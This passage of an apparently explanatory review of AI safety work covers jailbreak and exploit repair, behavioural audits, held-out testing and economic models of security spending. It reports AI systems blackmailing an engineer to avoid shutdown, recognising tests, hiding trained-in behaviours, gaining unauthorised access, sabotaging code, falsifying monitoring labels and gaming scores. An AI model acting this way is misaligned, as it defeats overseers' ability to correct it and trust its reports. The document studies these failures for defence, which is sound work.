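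| Version of the check | Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks that worked | Claude Opus 4.7's attacks that worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 76% | 61% |
| Fixed without source code or shared fixes | 20% | 61% |
| Fixed with both | 0% | 0% |

Without access to the code and to fixes from other tasks, the loop stopped early because the weak hacker found nothing more to exploit, but Claude's attacks still worked exactly as often as before. A lab would have been wrong to take its own attacker's failure as proof of safety. With that access, the same weak model prepared a check that blocked every attack from both stronger models. Labs have a similar advantage when they attack their own models, because they can see weights, filters and logs that outsiders can't.

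But Zhong and colleagues collected the stronger models' attacks once and replayed them against each version of the check, so neither model could adapt its attacks to the fixes. The test shows that fixes made using a weak attacker can block attacks written by a stronger one, but not that they would block new attacks the stronger one wrote after seeing the fixes.

The fixes also blocked legitimate solutions. On KernelBench, where the loop used a single reference solution for its third step, the final check rejected every legitimate solution from the two stronger models. Another repair raised acceptance to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude while still blocking all of the attacks.

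Results were weaker on Terminal Bench, whose 77 tasks vary much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exploit success rate fell from 39% to 17%, but only from 50% to 39% when it had hints based on exploits that people had discovered. The share of legitimate attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. All these fixes changed ordinary code, which blocks the same exploit every time, whereas retraining a model doesn't guarantee this.

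### Fixing cases or training from rules

Rapid response starts from an attack that worked, whereas Anthropic's classifiers start from written rules. In principle, rules should protect better against new families of jailbreaks, because the attacker wants the same information however the request is disguised. *AttentionSwitch* supports this idea, since training on undisguised harmful requests worked about as well as training that included jailbreaks.

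The best evidence that rules help against adaptive attackers comes from Anthropic's public tests, in which people who could learn from each refusal spent thousands of hours and found very few universal jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested small filters trained on known attacks and broke them 71% to more than 90% of the time. The two results aren't a fair comparison, because Anthropic's classifiers cover only a few subjects, such as chemical weapons, and check answers as well as requests. The small filters looked for prompt injections, which often contain nothing forbidden. A list of banned content won't catch an instruction in a stranger's email to delete a calendar entry, because the same instruction would be fine coming from the user.

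Anthropic's classifiers don't test rules alone, because their training examples also imitate known jailbreaks. No published study appears to have trained one filter from cases and another from rules with equal compute, then tested both against the same adaptive attackers. It is plausible that rules work better against new families of jailbreaks, but the advantage hasn't been measured.

### What is known at each distance

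The evidence gets weaker, and the results less favourable, as attacks move away from the ones a lab has fixed.

| Distance | Main results | What is still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rewording | One example and its imitations cut successful attacks by 99.6% | Whether the same method works as well on current models |
| A stronger attack of the same family | Protection usually holds, but attackers gain when both sides double their compute | Whether their advantage disappears in the largest models |
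| A new family | Co-training cut successful DAN attacks by 15% to 72%, while a narrow detector caught 99.98% of attacks | How to predict which families a fix will cover |
| An adaptive attacker | Attackers broke most published defences more than 90% of the time, but simple code protected known secrets | How much each successful attack costs |

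## Does training on the failures an audit finds change behaviour elsewhere?

Models also misbehave when nobody attacks them. A coding agent may cheat on a task it can't finish, hide a mistake from its user or exceed its instructions. Labs look for such failures with behavioural audits, which put a model in simulated situations and check what it does. Training on the cases an audit finds can make the model pass that audit without improving its behaviour elsewhere. Other kinds of training have improved behaviour more widely, but a lab can tell the difference only if it withholds some of the failures from training.

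### How an audit finds unprovoked failures

Anthropic released an open-source auditing tool in October 2025. Its announcement, *Petri*, describes AI agents that test a model in realistic conversations of many turns. A typical audit has three steps:

1. A researcher writes a short instruction naming a behaviour to look for, such as deceiving the user.
2. An auditor model invents a situation in which that behaviour might appear and plays it out with the model being tested.
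3. A judge model reads the conversation and scores the worst behaviour in it.

Some situations are *honeypots*, which give the model a tempting chance to misbehave. In one from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, a model handling a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him by threatening to reveal the affair, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Nobody in the scenario asks for anything forbidden, so a filter on users' requests would have nothing to block.

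### Training on dilemmas like the test

The obvious fix is to train the model on similar dilemmas. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared this with several alternatives by retraining Claude Sonnet 4 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models. Both models had finished pre-training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pre-training data couldn't have included it.

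Their main test averaged results across three fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They also ran Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a broader audit that they did not use in training.

Kutasov and colleagues first used Claude to write tens of thousands of dilemmas like those in the test. They trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well. In another version, the model also explained its ethical reasoning. To get those explanations, they gave the model instructions about honesty and respect for rules while it generated the answers, then removed the instructions before training.

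| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

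Training the model on thousands of correct decisions reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little on the first test, but adding the reasons for those decisions nearly eliminated it. However, training on dilemmas similar to the test's didn't reduce misbehaviour on the separate audit, so a lab that looked only at the first test would have wrongly concluded that it had fixed the problem.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar problem after release. Anthropic had trained it on these synthetic dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Opus 4.5 hadn't been trained on the dilemmas, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the dilemmas' effect.

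*Teaching Claude Why* considers direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak. But blackmail in a fictional company matters mainly as a sign of how the model might behave elsewhere, so training the model not to do it can remove the warning without removing the cause. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, likewise criticises such training for quietly making the evaluation less informative.

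### Advice, documents and stories

The last row of the table comes from training on conversations in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. For example, a user could reach a reasonable goal by getting around some form of oversight, and Claude advises them what to do. The model has no tools and takes no actions. This training still worked as well on the three dilemmas as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test, and it produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the separate audit.

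Most of the reduction in misbehaviour came from the quality of the advice. Claude wrote each answer and then revised it against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. (Anthropic also calls the classifiers' list of forbidden content a constitution, but that is a different document.) Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

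The smaller advice dataset saves little money. Training the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would cost about $2.50 instead of $71. The reason to choose the advice data is that training on it also improved behaviour on the separate audit.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well, without demonstrations of Claude answering anyone, and then gave it ordinary chat training. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations.

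One proposed explanation for misbehaviour is that a model without enough relevant safety training falls back on what it learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The stories may work by changing what the model expects an AI character to do.

These gains lasted through further reinforcement learning on a Haiku-sized model. Behaviour on the dilemmas also improved slightly faster when the researchers made the training more varied by adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations, even though the model never needed the tools.

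The results are limited because most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models, and the separate audit was a set of simulations run by the company that made the model. The researchers also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. OpenAI lists such cheating, known as *reward hacking*, as a common problem in its training and evaluations. Training on stories about honest AIs might do little to prevent it if the model keeps earning rewards for dishonest work.

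Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some training carried over to some other tests, all of them less varied than real use.

### Several tests are better than one

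Training aimed at benchmarks can also improve behaviour elsewhere if the benchmarks are varied enough. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents using Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to repair ten kinds of failure, including deception, reward hacking and excessive agreement with users. The agents worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions, and the scoring rewarded them only if they improved on every benchmark.

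The best repair for each failure also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. Repairs chosen using that hidden benchmark worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in Petri audits they reduced almost all of the failures. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Kutasov and colleagues had also found that training on data resembling a single test had little effect elsewhere. A lab that wants a broad repair therefore needs to find failures in several different settings first.

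These repairs could be cheap. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960 at Chen and colleagues' estimate of $4 an hour per agent. Training about 150 candidate repairs for half an hour each would add 75 GPU-hours, or $150 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Scoring and monitoring would cost extra. But the agents needed somebody to build benchmarks for the failure first, so this method can't repair a failure nobody has found.

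The repairs may also have done more damage than the headline result suggests. Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that clearly made a model less capable, but each check used only 200 to 300 questions and could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main experiments, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

In a more ambitious experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using about 2,400 training examples. The repaired model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent chose its repairs by their scores on that kind of audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than the results on hidden benchmarks.

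### When the model recognises the test

A model can also pass an audit because it notices that it is being audited. In the 2025 blackmail study, Anthropic found that the model misbehaved less when it said it was being tested than when it said the situation was real. According to a researcher's talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 scored a seemingly perfect 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests partly because it had become much better at recognising them.

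In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell substantially but not to zero. Some of the drop may have come from models recognising the tests, so their behaviour in ordinary use may have improved less.

More realistic tests should help. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to stop models from recognising an audit. A lab can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but this check is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

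Training can teach a model to hide a failure. Anthropic tested auditing methods on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours. In one group, the models admitted to the behaviour on more than half of held-out prompts. After the most effective training against confessing, the rate fell below 2%. The behaviours were still there, so an auditor who relied on asking the models about them would have wrongly concluded that they were fixed.

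### What testing before release missed

Incidents in real use show some of what audits miss. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures its existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A test that lasts a few minutes may end before such a model goes wrong.

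OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to behave better over long tasks. It reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This is encouraging evidence that fixing known failures can help in real use, probably because the tests resembled the model's later work. OpenAI also added monitoring, and judging whether the model itself improved requires separating the effect of monitoring from that of training.

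*V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026), a safety-engineering commentary, points out that the model broke a rule OpenAI had already published, which told models to ask before taking irreversible actions. The author calls this an "escape", meaning that a requirement existed, but the tests missed a violation of it and the failure got through. A lab could look for such gaps by checking whether it has tested each written rule across different situations, including long ones.

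OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework in September, starting with six cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had published 19, most of them from May or June. The latest four included two that OpenAI rated critical but didn't discover or disclose until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). For those two, both testing before use and monitoring during use seem to have failed.

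Other incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, came from failures somebody had already noticed, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) adds that some agents tried to conceal what they were doing and others cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Searching for more failures would have helped little if nobody had acted on the results.

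In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in earlier system cards, as it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but hadn't fixed them well enough.

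A model can also improve on one test and still fail in other ways. After Anthropic reported large improvements in the blackmail scenarios, researchers tested models in a wider range of simulated workplaces. In four case studies described by Anthropic, models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI, and coached whistleblowers.

Published incidents can't show what share of failures testing misses, because labs may catch and fix many others without publishing them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 24 cases from public documents in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, which probably reflects what the companies publish more than how their models behave. The catalogue excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so its cases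 could still help check whether a lab's simulations resemble real failures.

### Why some discoveries should stay out of training

If a lab trains on every failure it finds, it has none left for a held-out test and can't tell whether the repair worked.

Suppose an audit finds 1,000 failures. The lab trains on some of them and tests the repaired model once on each of the rest. If the model fails on a share p of n held-out cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately

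1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

This table assumes the repaired model fails on 10% of the held-out cases and the cases are independent. The last column uses the earlier 3/n rule to give the upper confidence bound on the failure rate if the model passed every case.

| Used for repair | Held out | Margin of error (percentage points) | Failure rate that a perfect result would rule out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
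| 1,000 | 0 | No estimate | None |
| 950 | 50 | ±8.3 | Above 6% |
| 900 | 100 | ±5.9 | Above 3% |
| 800 | 200 | ±4.2 | Above 1.5% |
| 700 | 300 | ±3.4 | Above 1% |
| 500 | 500 | ±2.6 | Above 0.6% |
| 100 | 900 | ±2.0 | Above 0.3% |

Increasing the held-out set from 50 to 200 cases halves the margin of error, but increasing it from 500 to 900 narrows the margin by only 0.6 points and leaves 100 cases for repair. Giving up 200 or 300 training cases probably does little harm, since a model can write more examples of a known failure, as Peng and colleagues had one do with jailbreaks.

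Comparing two repairs takes more cases than measuring one. Kutasov and colleagues' first experiment found a 7-point difference, between 22% and 15%. With 100 independent cases for each measurement, the margin of error on that difference would be 10.7 points, so the improvement could easily be luck. With 300 cases each, the margin would be 6.2 points. Testing both models on the same cases usually narrows it.

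The lab also needs to rerun the unrepaired model on the held-out cases, because a model that failed once won't necessarily fail every time. If the unrepaired model fails on only 40% of these cases in the rerun, a repaired model that fails on 10% has cut the failure rate by three-quarters. Comparing it with the 100% failure rate recorded during discovery would overstate the reduction as 90%.

These margins are too optimistic if many cases are variations on the same situation. Suppose the 1,000 failures come from 40 situations with 25 variations each. Splitting them at random would put variations of nearly every situation in both sets, so the test would mostly measure whether the model had learned those situations. Holding out eight whole situations would avoid this, but their 200 cases would provide less information than 200 independent ones. The effective number is

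n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of variations per situation and r is how strongly their results are correlated. With m = 25 and r = 0.2, the 200 cases are worth about 34 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 4.2 points to about 10. If the audit had found 200 situations with five variations each, holding out 40 of them would give a margin of about 5.6 points. A lab gets a much better test by looking for new situations than by collecting more variations of those it has.

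Held-out cases also lose their value if the lab keeps using them to choose between repairs. Suppose it tries 20 repairs that all have a true failure rate of 10% and tests each on a different random sample of 200 independent cases. The lowest measured failure rate will average about 6%, purely by luck. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 attempts at cheating by their agents, and 26 of these exploited this kind of luck by rerunning the same repair in the hope of a better score.

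A lab can use one held-out set of failures to choose a repair and another, which it opens only at the end, to measure it. With 1,000 failures, it might train on 600 and put 200 in each held-out set. If the final test reveals a serious problem and the lab trains on those cases, it needs new ones for the next test. The lab therefore has to keep looking for failures even after it has found more than it can repair.

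A lab can hold a case back from training and still protect users from it. The lab can block a dangerous action immediately with monitoring or narrower permissions, then test the retrained model in a sealed environment with those protections switched off. If the model still attempts the action there, the training hasn't fixed the failure.

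## How would the best split between finding and fixing be calculated?

The best split is the one where the last GPU-hour spent finding failures adds as much protection as the last GPU-hour spent fixing them. Simple models can turn that rule into a percentage, but the result ranges from no extra discovery to well over half the budget, depending on the inputs. Labs don't publish most of those inputs.

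### A simple formula

Let x be the share of a fixed budget that goes to discovery, leaving 1 − x for repair. As an illustration, suppose that

protection = x^a × (1 − x)^b

The two parts are multiplied because finding a failure protects nobody until someone repairs it, and a repair team needs failures to work on. The exponents describe how quickly returns fall. Doubling the compute for discovery raises protection by 23% if a = 0.3, and doubling the compute for repair raises it by 52% if b = 0.6.

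Moving a little compute from repair to discovery increases protection as long as a/x is larger than b/(1 − x). The best split is where the two are equal, which gives

x = a/(a + b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, the lab should spend one-third of its budget on discovery. These exponents are made up, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| | b = 0.3 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = 0.1 | 25% | 14% | 10% |
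| a = 0.3 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| a = 0.6 | 67% | 50% | 40% |

A lab loses little by getting the split slightly wrong. If one-third is best, devoting 20% or 50% of compute to discovery gives about 95% of the maximum protection. Devoting 10% gives 83%, and devoting 90% gives only 43%. A lab that chose one-third when the true value of a was 0.1 or 0.6 would lose 6% or 7% of the maximum protection, respectively.

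A better search tool doesn't necessarily change the best split. If it doubled what discovery achieves at every budget, protection would double at every split, so the best value of x would stay the same. The best split changes only if the tool also changes how quickly returns fall as discovery gets more compute.

Returns to search may fall faster as the budget grows. Böhme and Falk found that each tenfold increase in inputs uncovers about the same number of new software bugs. If model failures follow the same pattern, the exponent a is roughly 1/ln(n) after n inputs, or 0.14 after a thousand and 0.07 after a million. With b = 0.6, the best share of compute for discovery falls from 19% to 11%.

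The formula also ignores failures that a lab learns about for free, from users or published research. If these are worth as much as spending a share d of the budget on discovery, the best share becomes

x = (a − b × d)/(a + b)

With the original exponents, free discovery worth 20% of the budget lowers the best share for discovery from 33% to 20%. If it is worth 50%, the best share is zero. Some repairs don't require finding a failure first. Removing an agent's permission to delete files prevents deletions that nobody has seen yet, so the formula gives too much weight to discovery where such repairs are available.

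### Repairs that cover a whole family

In the formula, protection varies smoothly. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) instead count individual attacks and ask how long it takes to find and fix them all.

Suppose 1,000 attacks work on a model, and each round of testing tries one at random. If a repair blocks only the attack that the test found, progress slows as fewer unrepaired attacks remain. When k are left, the next new one takes 1,000/k rounds to find on average. Adding up these waits gives

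1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 rounds

The first 900 attacks take about 2,300 of these rounds, and the last 100 take nearly 5,200, including 1,000 for the final attack.

Now suppose the attacks belong to ten families of 100, and repairing any member of a family blocks all of it. The lab has to find only one attack from each family, which takes

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 rounds

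Broad repairs reduce the number of testing rounds by a factor of about 255, so they can be worthwhile even if each costs far more than a narrow one. Suppose a round of testing costs $1 and a narrow repair costs $10. Repairing the attacks one at a time costs about $17,485, of which 43% goes to testing. Ten family-wide repairs would cost less in total if each cost under about $1,745. At $1,000 each, the total would be about $10,029, of which only 0.3% would go to testing.

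Retesting strengthens the case for broad repairs. A lab that replayed every earlier attack after each narrow repair would run 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 replays, far more than the 7,485 rounds of searching. Making the repairs in ten batches of 100 would cut this to 5,500. Ten family-wide repairs, with one test attack per family, would need only 55.

The advantage shrinks if some families are rare. If nine families contain 110 attacks each and the tenth contains only 10, a random test has a 1% chance of hitting the tenth, so finding it takes 100 rounds on average. But even if a repair clears a family only one time in ten, clearing ten equal families takes about 293 rounds, still far fewer than 7,485, as long as repairs never undo earlier protection.

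### What the result assumes

Majumdar and Chavan prove that a lab will eventually block every attack in a finite set if three conditions hold:

- Every unrepaired attack always has at least some minimum chance of being found in the next round.
- Each attack that is found gets a repair that works.
- Later updates don't undo earlier repairs.

Real labs can fail on all three. An automated attacker that keeps using a narrow set of tricks may have no chance of finding a new kind of jailbreak. A repair may block the original wording but not variations of it. Further training can bring an old failure back, as it did with Tulu 3.

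A lab can still be sure of eventually finding an attack if its chance of finding it declines over time, but only if the decline is slow enough. If the chance in round t is 1/t, starting from the second round, the lab will eventually find the attack. If the chance is 1/t², there is a 50% chance that the lab never finds it, however long it searches. A lab that keeps using a method, but less and less, can therefore miss the failures that only this method finds.

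The set of possible attacks also grows when a model gets new tools or can read longer documents. If a lab repairs one attack per round while a new one becomes possible each round, it can eventually repair every attack and still always have at least one left to repair. Majumdar and Chavan's guarantee for each attack therefore doesn't mean a product is safe on any particular day.

One proposed way to check that repairs last is to keep a growing list of attacks that every future version of the model must block, along with harmless prompts that it must allow.

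### Spending enough to deter an attacker

The calculation so far assumes a fixed list of attacks, but real attackers decide how hard to search. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a game in which the defender invests first and the attacker sees that investment before choosing how much effort to put in.

The attacker and the defender race to find the same weakness. The defender finds and removes it at a rate m. If the attacker finds it first, the defender shuts down the exploit at a rate μ, so the exploit lasts 1/μ on average. For example, if μ is 2 per day, an exploit lasts half a day on average.

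A small amount of search effort wins the race with a probability of about r/m, where r is how quickly one unit of effort finds weaknesses. If a working exploit is worth v a day, that unit of effort gains the attacker v × r/(m × μ) on average. Searching isn't worthwhile if this is no more than c, the cost of a unit of effort. The defender therefore deters the attack when

m × μ ≥ θ, where θ = v × r/c

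The defender can reach this threshold by finding weaknesses sooner, shutting down exploits faster, or both. Let κ be the cost of raising m by one unit and η the cost of raising μ by one unit. To find the cheapest combination, replace μ with θ/m and minimise κ × m + η × θ/m. The minimum is at

m = √(η × θ/κ) and μ = √(κ × θ/η)

The total cost of each capability is then the same:

κ × m = η × μ = √(κ × η × θ)

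This holds when both rates are above the defender's starting levels. The total includes the value of those levels, so the new spending doesn't have to be equal.

In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, κ = 0.6, η = 1.2 and θ = 6.67, and both rates start at 1.

| | Proactive discovery | Response to incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest rate that deters | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| Total cost | 2.19 | 2.19 |
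| Cost of the starting level | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| New spending | 1.59 | 0.99 |

The new spending is 2.58, and 62% of it goes to proactive discovery. If the defender couldn't improve its response to incidents, it would have to raise the discovery rate to 6.67, which would require spending 3.40.

The equal totals follow from assuming that each extra unit of a given rate always takes the same amount of resources. This is the earlier formula with a = b = 1, which gives a share of one-half. If returns fell at different speeds, the defender would again need the fewest resources for deterrence by dividing the total in proportion to a and b. In this model, the split doesn't change when discovery takes more resources. If κ rose from 0.6 to 2.4, the defender would do half as much discovery at four times the resources per unit, and the total resources used for each capability would double to 4.38.

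### When deterrence costs too much

Deterring an attacker can cost more than the damage it prevents. In the example, the defender loses 8 per unit of time that an exploit works, and deterrence is barely the best choice. The next table shows the rates that minimise spending plus expected damage for different attacker search costs, with everything else unchanged.

| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Discovery rate | Response rate | Chance the attacker gets in | Share of new spending on proactive discovery |
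| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 73% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | 58% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 0% | 62% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | No new spending |

When attacks are cheap, the defender does best to accept that many will succeed and focus on ending them quickly. As attacks get more expensive, the defender can afford to deter them, and most of the new money goes to discovery. Once attacks are expensive enough, the starting defences deter the attacker without any new spending. A lab that doesn't know what an attack costs therefore can't use this model to decide whether to put most of its new money into proactive discovery or none of it.

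The model also defines discovery and repair differently from the way they have been used so far. Its "repair" means responding after an attacker has got in, while its "proactive discovery" includes both finding and fixing a weakness. A lab would have to divide κ further to get the share for discovery alone. If finding a weakness accounted for a third of κ and fixing it for the rest, discovery would be a sixth of the total cost, not half.

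Faster response also helps less when the harm is immediate. The model assumes that an exploit is worth more the longer it works. That may be true of a hijacked email assistant, but if a single answer could be catastrophic, a lab would have to rely much more on preventing the first successful exploit.

Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data. Their results show how a change in costs could change the best split, but do not give a percentage a lab could adopt.

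### When to stop testing

Software engineers have studied a narrower version of the problem since about 1980: how long to test a program before releasing it. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, describe the classical rule, developed by Goel and Okumoto. Suppose a program contains N bugs, testing finds each remaining bug at a rate q per day, a day of testing costs c, and fixing a bug before release saves s compared with fixing it afterwards. The best time to stop is after

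T = (1/q) × ln(N × q × s/c) days

At that point, another day of testing is expected to save as much as it costs. If N × q × s is no more than c at the start, testing isn't worthwhile. If fixing bugs after release would cost far more than the program is worth, never using the program is the better choice under this rule.

For example, if a program has 1,250 bugs, testing finds about 2% of the remaining ones each day, and finding a bug before release saves a fifth of the cost of a day of testing, the best time to stop is after about 80 days. If each bug found saved the full cost of a day of testing, the best time to stop would be after about 161 days, so a fivefold increase in the savings only doubles the testing time.

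Nobody knows the number of bugs in advance, but the statisticians Dalal and Mallows published a rule in 1988 that doesn't need it. Testing stops once the number of bugs found so far is no more than

(c/s) × (e^(q × t) − 1)/q

where t is the number of days of testing so far. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a short note on their paper, applies this to simulated data like those in the example. The rule stops testing after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 left. The simulation had started with 1,250, so the estimate was almost exactly right.

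The decision about when to stop testing also determines the split between finding and fixing, so the company doesn't have to choose the split in advance. If a day of testing costs $10,000 and fixing a bug before release costs $1,000, then after 82 days the company has spent $820,000 on finding bugs and $989,000 on fixing them, so finding accounts for 45% of the total. With the higher savings and 161 days of testing, finding would account for about 57%.

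*Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (Dalal and Mallows, 1990) explains that the cost of testing can include income lost by delaying the release, and the cost of releasing can include unhappy customers. An AI lab could use a similar rule for common failures such as wrongly refused requests. The rule is less suitable for jailbreaks, because attackers keep looking for new ones after release and a retrained model may regain old failures. It also assumes that someone can put a price on fixing a failure later, which makes little sense if the failure helps someone kill thousands of people.

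### How large should the security budget be?

These methods divide a budget or decide when to stop spending it. The best-known economic model of security is for calculating how much a company should spend in total. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) compare the cost of protection with the losses it prevents and find that a company should never spend more than 1/e, about 37%, of the loss it would expect without new spending.

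For example, suppose a company expects to lose $200 million, and spending z million dollars divides that loss by 1 + z/100. Spending $100 million would halve the loss, but the $100 million saved would only cover the spending. The company does best by spending about $41 million, which reduces the expected loss to $141 million. This spending is 21% of the original expected loss, well below the 37% limit.

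The limit holds for two families of functions linking spending to the chance of a breach, but not for every reasonable function. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives examples that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but where the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Slightly relaxing one condition raises that to nearly 100%.

Spending can also be worth more when the attacker reacts to it. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, find that a defender facing a rational attacker may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss. The best amount can jump from that amount to zero when the system's initial vulnerability changes slightly. They conclude that Gordon and Loeb's model underestimates the necessary spending in many cases.

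Defences also lose value over time. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) adds this loss to the Gordon-Loeb model, along with attacks that come in bursts. If protection loses 10% of its value each month, a company has to spend 10% of that value every month to maintain it. The results favour adjusting spending as attacks arrive over setting it in advance. For an AI lab, that would mean keeping some compute free for repairs after a new jailbreak spreads.

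The 37% limit is a weak guide for AI labs because Gordon and Loeb count only the company's own losses, while the public would bear much of the harm from a dangerous AI model. They also say their model isn't meant for catastrophic losses.

### How much compute should safety get?

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how much of a lab's compute should go to safety and which other uses it should come from. This decision comes before any split between finding and fixing. In the model, the lab starts with 50% of its compute for research that makes its models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything.

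The danger in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan assumes a 75% chance of this without extra safety work, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The results depend on this and similar assumptions, and are not estimates of the actual risk.

In the main case, customers give up 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. Value grows with the square root of compute, so customers can keep 88.5% of the value with about 78% of their compute. Their share of the lab's compute falls from 45% to about 35%, and safety's share rises from 5% to 14.77%.

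Nearly tripling the compute for safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. It makes the research only about 36% faster, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns. Spending more of the compute early lowers the probability further, to 51%. Safety research then starts with more than a third of all compute, and its share gradually falls back to 5%. Spending early helps because early findings protect every later model, and because customers lose less while models are weaker and the lab has less compute.

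Taking compute from capability research instead would give safety research more time, but customers would wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research frees up at the end. In the main case, taking compute from customers is better if they could use more than 63.5% of the lab's compute after the 18 months. Below that, the lab should take some from capability research too.

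That answer changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the compute, in which case the extra safety compute should come from capability research. Gan calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 didn't go to serving paying customers. This suggests that Anthropic is above the threshold, but the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

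Gan also tests what happens if the lab has to choose a split before it knows how well safety research works. Not knowing whether safety work also makes models more capable matters more than not knowing how productive it is. With the main budget, not knowing about the capability effect could leave the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a better-informed choice would. Repair work often makes models more capable as well as safer, as in the earlier example of the coding agent that deletes folders.

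The biggest unknown is how much safety research affects risk. Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this. Gan finds that if safety research were less than 57% as productive as he or she assumes, no division of compute would let a lab both keep the monthly risk near 1% and finish no more than 12 months late.

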